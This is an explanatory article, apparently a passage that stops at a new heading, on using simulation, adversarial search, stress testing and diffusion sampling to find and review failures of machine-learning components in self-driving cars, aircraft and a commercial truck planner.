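# Using simulation to find why machine-learning components fail, and the manual review that explains the failures

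## Failures, causes and what a simulator can show

Developers of self-driving cars, autonomous aircraft and similar machines test them in simulators, which are programs that compute what the machine's sensors would pick up in an artificial world and how the machine would then move through it. One purpose is to find the conditions under which the machine fails because of a machine-learning (ML) component, a part whose behaviour comes from training data, such as a neural network that locates cars and pedestrians in camera images. The simulator produces failing runs but doesn't explain them. People have to do that, largely through manual review, in which they look through the runs and judge which failures are real, what they have in common and what caused them. Much of the published work concerns road vehicles, but engineers have applied the same methods to other machines, including a system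 that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera.

### From a wrong output to a crash

Most self-driving software is a chain of modules. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes the chain shared by two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to identify obstacles, lane markings and the state of traffic lights. Localisation estimates where the car is on a detailed map. Prediction estimates where each obstacle will go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Perception and prediction rely heavily on neural networks. End-to-end systems replace part or all of the chain with a single network that maps camera images directly to driving commands.

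A component failure is an output of the ML component that is wrong beyond a stated tolerance. A system-level failure occurs when the whole vehicle breaches a requirement, for example by colliding with something. A component failure does not always cause a system-level one. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compare a car on a divided highway that misjudges the position of a vehicle on the opposite side with one that fails to detect a pedestrian straight ahead. Both are perception failures, but misjudging the other vehicle's position will probably not affect the drive.

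*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) measured how often perception failures lead to collisions. A simulated car drove through cross traffic at a junction without traffic lights 18,356 times. In 9,661 of those runs, the researchers corrupted the information passed from perception to the module that decides how to drive. Across all kinds of corruption, the odds of a collision roughly tripled. Missed detections multiplied the odds by 5.2, and delayed information multiplied them by 1.8. A linear drift in perceived positions brought the car closer to other traffic but produced no statistically significant rise in collisions (the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 2.74 times the baseline odds, so a real rise remains possible). The baseline odds were only about one in a hundred, so even with missed detections more than nine runs in ten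 ended without a collision. These ratios come from one junction and a deliberately simple controller and would not carry over to a real car, but it is probably still true there that most component failures don't cause a collision and that some kinds are much worse than others.

### Three meanings of "the cause"

The "cause" of a failure can mean any of three things. The triggering condition is the circumstance in the environment that brings out the failure, such as a strong shadow across the road. The component at fault is the module whose output was wrong. The third is the reason the module could not handle that circumstance, which is usually a gap in the training data or the design.

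A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates all three. On the evening of 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's own data, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets them out:

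| Seconds before impact | The system's classification | The system's predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
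| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The software used an object's past positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions every time the object's class changed. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and it generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. As a woman walked steadily across the road, the software therefore passed the planning stage a series of new objects, most of them standing still or moving along the next lane. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then withheld braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The SUV was travelling at about 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

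The triggering condition was a pedestrian with a bicycle, crossing at night and away from a crosswalk. The darkness probably did not matter, since radar and lidar do not need daylight and both had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The components at fault were perception, which never classified her as a pedestrian, and prediction, which kept losing her track. The underlying gap was in the design, which the NTSB found made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. However, the agency's formal "probable cause" was that the operator was looking at her phone.

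So a claim about a root cause has to specify its level. In the sense that simulation can test, a factor is a root cause if changing it while holding all else fixed removes the failure. At Tempe, several factors at different levels may meet that definition, including the operator's attention, the rule that discarded the tracking history, and the pedestrian's choice of where to cross.

Investigators do not always trace a failure to the design or the data. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) identifies the triggering condition (a towed vehicle that persistently fails to track behind the towing one) and the faulty function (prediction of its motion), but lists the cause as "NR" (not reported).

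The idea of a root cause is narrower in ordinary software engineering. Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware into 13 categories of root cause, such as a wrongly implemented algorithm or a missing condition check, and none of the named categories is a shortage of training data. But a neural network can run exactly as its programmers intended and still give a wrong answer for an input unlike anything in its training set, as Antonante and colleagues point out, so this kind of failure can occur without a faulty line of code.

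### Replay, closed loop and real hardware

The cheapest way to test an ML component is to replay recorded data. The tester feeds the network a fixed sequence of images and compares its outputs with the right answers. For a network that steers a car, a common score is the mean absolute error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_i-\hat{\theta}_i\right|,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the correct steering angle for image $i$, usually the one that a human driver chose, and $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the network's. Nothing that the network does affects the next image. In closed-loop simulation it does: the steering command moves the simulated car, and the next image shows the road from the new position.

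Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three publicly available steering networks in replay and in closed loop, with more than 700 scenarios in total. Large errors in replay always went with severe safety violations in closed loop, but many closed-loop violations occurred without a large prediction error. The group's earlier paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), shows how that happens. In one scenario the errors on single images were all acceptably small, but they accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and pointing only one degree away from the lane's direction moves sideways by about 35 centimetres every second, so it drifts 1.5 metres in a little over four seconds.

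So a system can fail without any component failing, if the tester sets the component's tolerance image by image. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which replay could substitute for closed-loop testing, which would save a lot of computing time, but found none that predicted agreement between the two with a probability above 71%.

These results seem to conflict with the junction experiment, where most of the corrupted runs ended safely. The most likely explanation is that the systems were designed differently. The steering networks controlled the wheels directly, so no later module could compensate for an error. The car at the junction had a controller that waited for a gap in the traffic, and without injected errors the car stayed more than eight metres from the nearest vehicle on average.

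Closed-loop simulation can also include real equipment. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe the usual range:

- In model-in-the-loop testing, the driving logic and the world are both computational models.
- In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual driving software runs against a simulated world.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, physical equipment such as the car's control computer receives simulated inputs.
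- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car drives while some or all of its surroundings are virtual.

They caution that these labels are not enough to tell which parts of a test are real, and they classify every experiment separately by its scenario, other road users, perception, localisation, actuation and control computer. For example, suppose a real car on a test track brakes for a virtual pedestrian that the tester inserted directly into the car's list of obstacles. The test gives good evidence about the brakes but none about whether the camera network would have detected the pedestrian.

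### Why simulate, and how a simulator can mislead

Testing on public roads is slow and exposes other people to the failures the tester is looking for. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that a developer would need to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can require new evidence. A rare failure can also come after a great deal of ordinary driving. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times before it happened.

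A simulator can run dangerous situations in parallel at low cost, and it lets the tester repeat one of them with a single detail changed. Flaky simulations, which give different outcomes when the same test runs twice, make these comparisons somewhat less reliable. A simulator can also create conditions that recorded data may lack. The real driving data that Ul Haq and colleagues examined contained only sunny weather, but their simulator could add rain and snow. Because the simulator holds the true state of its world, including the exact position of every object, a tester can check a network's output against the truth without labelling images by hand.

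After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated what the SUV's factory-fitted collision avoidance system would have done if Uber had not disabled it during automated driving. Nobody could have tested this with a live pedestrian. Volvo's engineers modelled 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. However, the model assumed ideal sensors. If real sensors would have done worse on that road at night, the simulation overstates how well the system would have performed.

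False confidence occurs when a system passes in simulation but would fail in reality. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not occur in reality, and it leads engineers to investigate a defect in the simulator instead of one in the car. Both arise from the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Reviewers may spot a false alarm because they look at failing runs. Manual review of failures cannot reveal false confidence, because it does not cover the runs that passed, and hardly anyone looks through those.

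### From a failing run to a repair

Finding a failure is testing, and what comes after it is debugging. In January 2026 Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided debugging into four tasks:

- Simplification starts from everything in the scenario, $E=\{e_1,\dots,e_n\}$, and looks for a minimal subset $E'\subseteq E$ with which the failure still occurs. Cutting a long recording down to the frames that matter also counts.
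- Localisation looks for the minimal set of elements inside the system (modules, messages between modules, lines of code) on which the failure depends.
- Explanation produces an account, in terms that a person can follow, of why the failure occurs and how it spreads through the system.
- Repair looks for a minimal set of changes after which the failure no longer occurs.

Simplification is used to find the triggering condition, and localisation to find the component at fault. Neither is aimed at finding a gap in the training data, because localisation searches parts of the software, and Shaw and colleagues leave general methods for repairing neural networks outside their main scheme. Explanation is therefore the main way to look for such a gap when the component uses ML.

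Driving systems are hard to debug because they run in a closed loop, where every output changes later inputs. A single run calls each module hundreds or thousands of times. Unlike a crashed program, a failed run rarely stops at the faulty step. Different causes can also lead to the same outcome. For example, a car that hits the vehicle ahead may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but never sent the signal to brake.

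Few researchers have worked on any of this. Shaw and colleagues searched for publications from January 2015 to February 2025, got 6,641 results, screened the 2,000 most relevant and ended with 15 papers on debugging autonomous driving systems. Two of those papers catalogue bugs and their fixes but propose no debugging method. For testing, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers 91 studies on generative AI alone, which is used mainly for tasks such as generating test scenarios, and Lambertenghi and colleagues found 235 studies on the reality gap in driving tests. The three surveys used different inclusion rules, and the count of 15 leaves out general research on explaining neural networks, some of which a debugging engineer would use. A broader rule would raise the debugging count, but probably not to the level of the testing surveys.

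The work goes roughly in this order. The tester writes down an exact rule for what counts as a failed run, then searches the scenario parameters (quantities the tester can set, such as the time of day or another car's speed) for runs that fail by that rule. Someone then discards the failures that are not real. Reviewers study the rest, often with software that groups similar runs, until they suspect a cause. They test the suspected cause by changing one thing and running the scenario again, and they check on a track, a road or an airfield whether the failure also occurs outside the simulator. Failures too rare to turn up in ordinary testing need a separate estimate of how often they would happen. The developers then fix the system, test it again and present the evidence to whoever decides whether it is safe enough to use.

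## Defining a failure and searching for it

Before a search starts, the tester has to decide which scenario parameters may change, which rule a run must break to count as failed, and where in the system errors may enter. Each decision excludes some failures from the search, so finding no failures may reflect the set-up more than the vehicle's performance.

### What to vary

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues simulated a car driving past parked vehicles while a pedestrian crossed the road from between two of them. A neural network detected vehicles and people in the rendered camera images, and a simple controller braked or steered when it predicted a collision. The team varied 16 parameters: the colour and model of each of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and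 trousers, whether there was fog, the starting positions of the test car and one other vehicle, and the pedestrian's walking speed. With only four values each for the positions and the speed, there are 31.25 billion combinations.

The colour of a pedestrian's trousers can matter to a neural network. A follow-up paper, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019), shows a scene in which the detector finds a pedestrian in white trousers but misses the white car nearby. With a different model of white car and nothing else changed, the detector finds the car but misses the pedestrian. No single parameter explains errors like these, so changing one parameter at a time would be a poor way to look for them.

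A covering array reduces the number of runs. It is a short list of tests that contains every combination of values for any two parameters, or for any three or more if the tester can run more tests. For the 16 parameters above, 47 tests contain all 2,562 pairs of values. These tests can still miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

A search cannot find a triggering condition in a parameter that the tester holds fixed. The position of the sun was not among the 16 parameters, and the car had a camera but no radar or lidar. No search of that scenario could therefore have revealed a failure that depends on a low sun or on conflicting readings from two sensors.

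The ranges matter too, because wide ranges produce plenty of collisions, many of which reveal little about the network. In one scenario of the 2019 study, the car could start at anything from 10 to 30 metres per second, and it was 1.4 seconds from the pedestrian when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At 30 metres per second, that leaves 42 metres. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of almost 11 m/s², more than most cars can manage, so the car could stop in time only if it had started to brake earlier.

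Some parameters set only how a run begins, and others set what another road user does during it. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, searched both kinds in a simple two-lane highway simulator. They first trained an adversary, a second car that learned when to change lane, speed up or slow down to make the test car crash. They then replayed the adversary's successful moves from different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. For the same number of runs, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than using the adversary alone, which varied its behaviour from roughly one starting layout.

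### What counts as a failure

Tuncali and colleagues warn that the rule "the vehicle should not collide with anything" is too strict when the search also controls another road user, because a search that can steer a second car will find ways to drive it into the first.

Humeniuk and colleagues therefore count a collision only if the other car left enough room when it began its manoeuvre. For a test car travelling at $v_f$ behind another at $v_l$, their safe gap is

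$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2b}+v_f\tau+d_{\min},$$

where $b$ = 5 m/s² is the hardest braking available to both cars, $\tau$ = 0.2 seconds is the reaction time and $d_{\min}$ = 5 metres is a margin. Suppose that the test car is travelling at 25 metres per second when a car travelling at 20 pulls in ahead of it. The safe gap is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. If the other car pulls in 40 metres ahead and the test car still hits it, the run counts as a failure. If it pulls in 20 metres ahead, the run does not count. This keeps the search away from hopeless situations, but real drivers do cut in too close, and the rule hides how the system copes with them.

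A rule can also apply to a component. Tuncali and colleagues wrote one that requires a sensor to detect a visible obstacle within a set time, and another that limits how long the estimated position of an object may be badly wrong. Under a third rule, which links the component to the system, a run fails if a sensor misses or misplaces a visible object for a set period and a collision follows shortly afterwards. This helps testers looking for crashes in which perception played a part. As they point out, the rule establishes only that the error came before the crash. It also misses crashes in which perception worked but planning failed. It would probably have missed the Tempe crash too, since the sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time.

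Rules are also useful for failures other than collisions. The detector in the 2019 study classified part of a shadow as a vehicle. A car that brakes hard for shadows may never collide with anything, so the team also wrote a rule against braking for long when no collision is predicted, and against braking and releasing too often.

### Scoring a run

A pass or a fail gives a search little to work with, since it doesn't separate a run that nearly failed from one that was never in danger. A robustness score does. For the rule "keep at least 2 metres away", the score is the smallest value of the distance minus 2 over the whole run:

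$$\rho=\min_t\,\bigl(d(t)-2\bigr).$$

The run passes if the score is positive and fails if it is negative. Here are three short runs, with the distance to the nearest object measured once a second:

| Run | Distances (m) | Distance minus 2 (m) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0, 6.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 7.0, 4.0, 2.5, 3.0 | +2.5 | pass |
| B | 8.0, 4.0, 2.3, 3.1 | 6.0, 2.0, 0.3, 1.1 | +0.3 | pass |
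| C | 7.0, 3.0, 1.2, 2.6 | 5.0, 1.0, −0.8, 0.6 | −0.8 | fail |

A search for failures would leave run A alone and try small changes to run B, which was 30 centimetres from failing.

Testers usually write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Software can then compute the score from the rule. For "always", the score is the minimum over time, as above. For "eventually", it is the maximum, because the requirement only has to hold at one moment. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their scores, and two joined by "or" get the higher.

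Small changes in a rule's wording can reverse a verdict. Suppose the rule allows the car to come closer than 2 metres as long as it is clear again within one second. At each moment, the tester now takes the higher of the current value and the next one. For run C this gives 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6. The lowest is +0.6, so run C passes.

The score depends only on what the tester put into the rule. Run C would score −0.8 whether the car was driving slowly through a car park or at motorway speed. It would also score −0.8 if the car had stayed at 1.2 metres for a minute.

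Scores close to zero can be more useful to find than the lowest score. In their 2018 study, Tuncali and colleagues searched for these scores, which correspond to what they call glancing cases, meaning near misses or collisions at very low speed. These cases show the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and the car can often avoid them with a modest improvement.

### Where the errors enter

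The tester can disturb the sensor data and run the real neural network on it, or leave the network out and put errors directly into the list of objects that perception passes to the planner.

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for image disturbances that would make a simulated Cessna stray from the centreline of a taxiway. Their software reduced each picture from a wing-mounted camera to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and a small neural network turned the pixels into rudder commands. The search could change the brightness of every pixel by a limited amount, and a run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline. In the failure they examined most closely, the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. When they replayed the same search strategy from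 other starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge of the taxiway. The researchers could make this connection because the network was processing pictures of the taxiway. But slight changes to every pixel don't happen on a real taxiway, and they suggest skid marks and reflective puddles as better disturbances to try.

Rendering images and running a network on them takes a lot of computing. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) recommends replacing both with a perception error model for large test campaigns. *CoPEM* (2022) defines such a model as one that takes the true state of the simulated world, $W$, and returns the perceived state,

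$$\tilde{W}=W+\mathcal{E},$$

where the error $\mathcal{E}$ can shift an object or remove it from the list. According to an argument that *PEM* (2023) takes from earlier work, the simulator does not need photorealistic images as long as the errors that reach the planner have the same distribution as real ones. That is probably right about the planner, but the condition is demanding, and the tester gives up any chance of learning which shadow or paint colour caused an error. The search also cannot find a kind of error that the model leaves out. A model that only shifts positions, for example, will never make an object vanish, so it leaves out the missed detections that proved so dangerous in the junction experiment.

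Object-level errors can still expose weaknesses that ordinary tests of perception miss. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) fitted an error model to a leading object detector and tuned a simulated driving system until 100 random samples from the model caused no collision in any of five scenarios. They then searched for errors that did cause one, first by deleting one vehicle from the perceived scene for the whole run. If that caused a crash, they shortened the deletion as far as they could while the crash still happened. They then restored detections at random, with small position errors, and kept each change that improved the detector's apparent accuracy and still led to a crash.

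The search found collisions in all five scenarios. In a left turn, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a collision. Most of the error sequences that led to collisions scored better on standard measures of perception quality than 99% of the detector's real output. A tester who looked only at those measures would therefore have rated the perception as excellent in a run that ended in a crash.

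### How the searches work

Write $x$ for the full sequence of disturbances in one run and $p(x)$ for the disturbance model, the assumed probability density of each sequence. The tester would ideally like a sample of failures in the proportions in which they would occur:

$$p(x\mid\text{fail})\;\propto\;\mathbf{1}[x\text{ leads to failure}]\;p(x).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the run fails and zero otherwise, so the formula discards every sequence that ends safely and keeps the relative likelihoods of the rest.

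In **random sampling**, the tester draws a sequence from $p(x)$, runs it, keeps it if it fails, and repeats. The failures occur in the right proportions, and their frequency gives an estimate of the failure rate, but this can take a very long time. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) sampled a simulated lunar lander that missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. They needed two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core. A truck with its full driving software is far slower to simulate than a lunar lander.

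**Optimisation** uses the robustness score to decide what to try next. Simulated annealing, a common method, starts from one set of scenario parameters, makes a small random change and runs the simulation again. If the score falls, the search continues from the new parameters. If the score rises, the search sometimes continues from them anyway to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum, but it does so less often as time goes on. Tuncali and colleagues used simulated annealing on a scenario in which another car runs a red light, and found a failing run after 58 simulations. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of scenarios and creates new ones by combining and altering those with the lowest scores.

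The search can also start from a near miss. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, which takes runs that passed and forecasts when the test car's path would have crossed another road user's. Foresee extracts a few seconds around that moment, changes the nearest vehicle's model or steering, and runs the clip again. It exposed 128.7% more failures than a version that picked the moments at random, and found them about 2.5 times as fast.

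Guided search does not always beat random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an experiment in which reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) had beaten random testing, and did not confirm the result. A redesigned learner did beat random testing. Humeniuk and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm produced more valid failures than an existing learned adversary that was rewarded equally for every collision. Their own learned adversary, rewarded only for valid collisions, did better than the genetic algorithm. The reward seems to matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

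**Adaptive stress testing** uses reinforcement learning to look for the failure that is most likely under $p(x)$. An agent controls the disturbances. At each time step it picks one, the simulator applies it, and the vehicle responds. The simulator then returns two pieces of information: how probable the disturbance was and whether the run has failed. The usual reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -\alpha-c\,d_{\min} & \text{if the run ends without failure}\\ \log p(a_t) & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

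where $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $d_{\min}$ is how close the run came to failing, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, adding their log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so among failing runs the agent earns most from the likeliest.

The penalty $\alpha$ has to be large. Suppose a quiet run has log-probabilities that add up to −10 and ends safely, while a run with enough disturbance to cause a crash has log-probabilities that add up to −60. With $\alpha$ = 20 and the distance term ignored, the quiet run scores −30, which is higher than the crash's −60, so the agent learns to do almost nothing. With $\alpha$ = 1,000, the quiet run scores −1,010 and the crash scores much higher. The $d_{\min}$ term gives the agent some guidance before it has ever caused a crash, because it penalizes near misses less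 than safer runs.

In the taxiing simulation, Julian and colleagues combined stress testing with a tool that calculates which change to an image would move the rudder command most, so the agent had to choose only the strength and direction of the disturbance instead of 128 separate pixel values. In the simplest version, the agent could push the aircraft off the taxiway when it was allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.8% of the brightness range, but not at 2.7%. For comparison, they had the agent use random image noise, picking the most effective of 5,000 samples at each step. Even with a limit of 3.5%, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline.

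A variant in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) runs two systems at once and rewards the agent when one fails and the other does not. A developer could use it to find what a software update has made worse.

Stress testing tends to find one way of failing and then repeat it, a problem known as mode collapse. Delecki and colleagues measured this on the lunar lander by comparing each method's failures with 1,000 failures from the brute-force sample. In stress testing, 91% of runs failed, but those failures were close to only about 3% of the brute-force failures.

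**Diffusion-based failure sampling** is their alternative. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps, and many image generators work this way. Here it generates sequences of disturbances, and the tester can ask for sequences with a particular robustness score. The method works as follows:

1. Draw sequences from $p(x)$, run them and record their scores.
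2. Find the score that separates the worst 30% or 50% of runs from the rest. This becomes the threshold.
3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences paired with their scores.
4. Ask the model for new sequences with scores anywhere between the threshold and outright failure, and run them to get their true scores.
5. Lower the threshold to match the new results, add the new runs to the data, and retrain on the low-scoring ones.
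6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Each round produces runs that are somewhat closer to failing than the last, so the model can start without any example failures. On the lunar lander, 67% of the finished model's runs failed, and 88% of the failures found by brute force were close to one of the model's runs. On a ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, with 1,200 disturbance values per run, this coverage was 98%, compared with 0.2% for stress testing.

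Diffusion models can miss failures too. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained one model on all the directions from which another car could enter a junction, and the model missed the failures from some of them. The researchers had to train a separate model for each direction, which works only if the tester already knows how to divide up the problem.

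### A commercial truck planner

Researchers demonstrated most of these methods on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied stress testing and diffusion sampling to commercial software for self-driving trucks. The team came from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, the trucking company that supported the work.

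In the highway cut-in scenario, a car merges into the lane of a simulated truck. At every time step, the search added an error to the truck's estimate of the nearest vehicle's position. Because this disturbance is object-level, the study tested how the planner responds to perception errors, not whether a perception network would make them.

The error had a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviations of

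$$\sigma_x=0.02\,x+1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma_y=0.00625\,y+0.2,$$

where $x$ is the distance to the other vehicle along the road and $y$ the distance across it. With the distances in metres, a car 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side gets a typical error of 2 metres along the road and 22 centimetres across it.

As a baseline, the team gave the same kind of random noise to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following other traffic that earlier studies had often used. It crashed in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner did not crash at all under random sampling, but both learned searches found collisions:

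| | Random sampling | Stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Time for evaluation | 26 h 14 min | 5 h 32 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Runs with a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | none found | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability of the noise | not comparable | −2,870 | −1,491 |
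| Average squared impact speed | none found | 165 | 115 |

(The 3.1% is the published figure. Nine collisions in 300 runs is 3.0%.)

Warner and colleagues report that 300 runs of each learned search found failures where 2,000 random runs found none, but that comparison leaves out training. Including training, each learned search used 1,300 runs. Before the main experiment, the team also tried about 15 settings for the stress-testing agent, at 300 runs each. At the study's cloud price of $1.20 an hour, training and evaluation together still cost only about $17 for stress testing and $20 for diffusion sampling, compared with $31 for random sampling.

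The 94.6% measures how well the agent had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck fails in normal use. The log-probabilities measure how unlikely the agent's noise was. The gap between −2,870 and −1,491 means that, under the assumed noise model, a typical stress-testing failure was roughly $10^{599}$ times less likely than a typical diffusion failure. Some of that gap may come from differences in how long the runs lasted, since the sum stops at the collision. Even so, the stress-testing failures look practically impossible if the noise model is right. In the tuning runs, the agent with the smallest penalty $\alpha$ crashed the truck 45% of the time, while the agent with the largest crashed it 96% of the time but used much less likely noise.

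The diffusion failures had about the same log-probability as ordinary random noise, yet 2,000 samples of random noise produced no collision. This is possible because a density applies to one exact sequence. For example, if the error is one standard deviation at each of 40 steps, a sequence in which every error points left has the same density as one in which the errors alternate between left and right. But only about one in a trillion patterns of left and right points left throughout, so random sampling would almost never draw it. Sadeghi and colleagues similarly note that each failure they found was likely according to the error model, but that slight changes usually made the crash disappear and nobody could calculate the total probability of all such cases.

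Warner and colleagues sorted the nine diffusion collisions by the deceleration the truck would have needed to avoid the crash. Four required more than 7 m/s², the most the truck's brakes can deliver, so the team classed them as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

The planner may have had a chance to prevent some of the four "unavoidable" collisions, because braking too late can make an avoidable collision unavoidable. A truck closing on a car at 10 metres per second needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² when the gap is 20 metres, but at 10 m/s² when the gap is 5 metres. On average, the required deceleration passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time-to-collision warning came 2.24 seconds before impact.

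Nine collisions are also too few to establish the paper's conclusion that diffusion sampling finds a wider variety of failures on this planner. The evidence for this is much better on the simpler problems.

**Eigenfailures.** The team next looked for common patterns in 300 failures from the stress-testing agent. (They did not do this for the diffusion failures.) Each failure is a long list of numbers, one error per time step and direction. Principal component analysis finds a small set of patterns over time that, added together in different amounts, reproduce as much of the variation between the lists as possible. If $D$ is the table of failures with one row per run, and the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest patterns, then

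$$D^*=DV_k$$

describes each run by $k$ numbers. The researchers grouped the results into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a full sequence of errors with

$$\hat{D}=D^*V_k^{T}+\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average failure. They call the three resulting sequences eigenfailures. When they injected these into the simulation, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. Separately, the trained agent caused a collision in all 200 runs in which they moved the cut-in 5 metres nearer or farther away.

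The eigenfailures give a reviewer three sequences to examine instead of 300, and the largest values in the patterns fell just before the collision, which suggests where to look. However, the first three patterns captured only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. The greater variation in that direction also doesn't show that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, as the paper infers. The noise model already made errors along the road several times larger, and principal component analysis measures how failures differ from one another, not what caused them. If nearly all the failures share the same sideways error, that error will show little variation but may well be the one that matters.

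Warner and colleagues assumed the noise distribution rather than measuring it. They chose it as an upper limit on how inaccurate perception is allowed to be, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a reasonable way to test against a specification, and it avoids an expensive study of one particular set of sensors. But the distribution limits only the size of the errors, and it treats each time step separately. A badly calibrated sensor could meet the limit and still place every car slightly too far to the left all day, an event to which the model assigns a probability of one in a trillion. A real network can also miss a car altogether, which this search could not simulate. The result therefore shows only that the truck would crash in this simulator if perception erred in these ways. The study did not test whether it would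 also crash on a road.

**Some features of the failures came from the search itself.** To cause a cut-in collision, the errors had to push the car's perceived position to the left. In the eigenfailures, the agent first pushed it to the right, which the crash did not require. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the way the agent pursues its reward. Someone who saw only the eigenfailures might conclude that the planner has trouble with a car that seems to swerve right and then left, and could spend weeks working on the wrong defect.

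A swing like this is sometimes needed to cause the failure. In the taxiing simulation, with a pixel limit of 3.5%, a constant push to the left was too weak to take the aircraft off the taxiway. The agent succeeded only by turning it right first and then sharply left. Swings that are needed and swings that are accidents of the search look much alike in a recording, but removing the first half of the swing and running the simulation again can tell them apart.

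## Discarding failures that are not real

A reviewer first has to decide whether a failing run is worth explaining. The run may pass when repeated, or the failure may come from a simulator error. The scenario may be one that would not occur on a real road, or the car may have had no way to avoid the crash. Checking usually takes less time than the search. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), the searches for failures in three lane-keeping systems took about 1,395 hours, while re-running more than 6,000 failing tests took a little over 25.

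Throwing out a real failure is usually worse than keeping a false alarm, because nobody may ever look at the discarded run again. It therefore makes sense to set doubtful runs aside with a note of the reason instead of deleting them.

### Running it again

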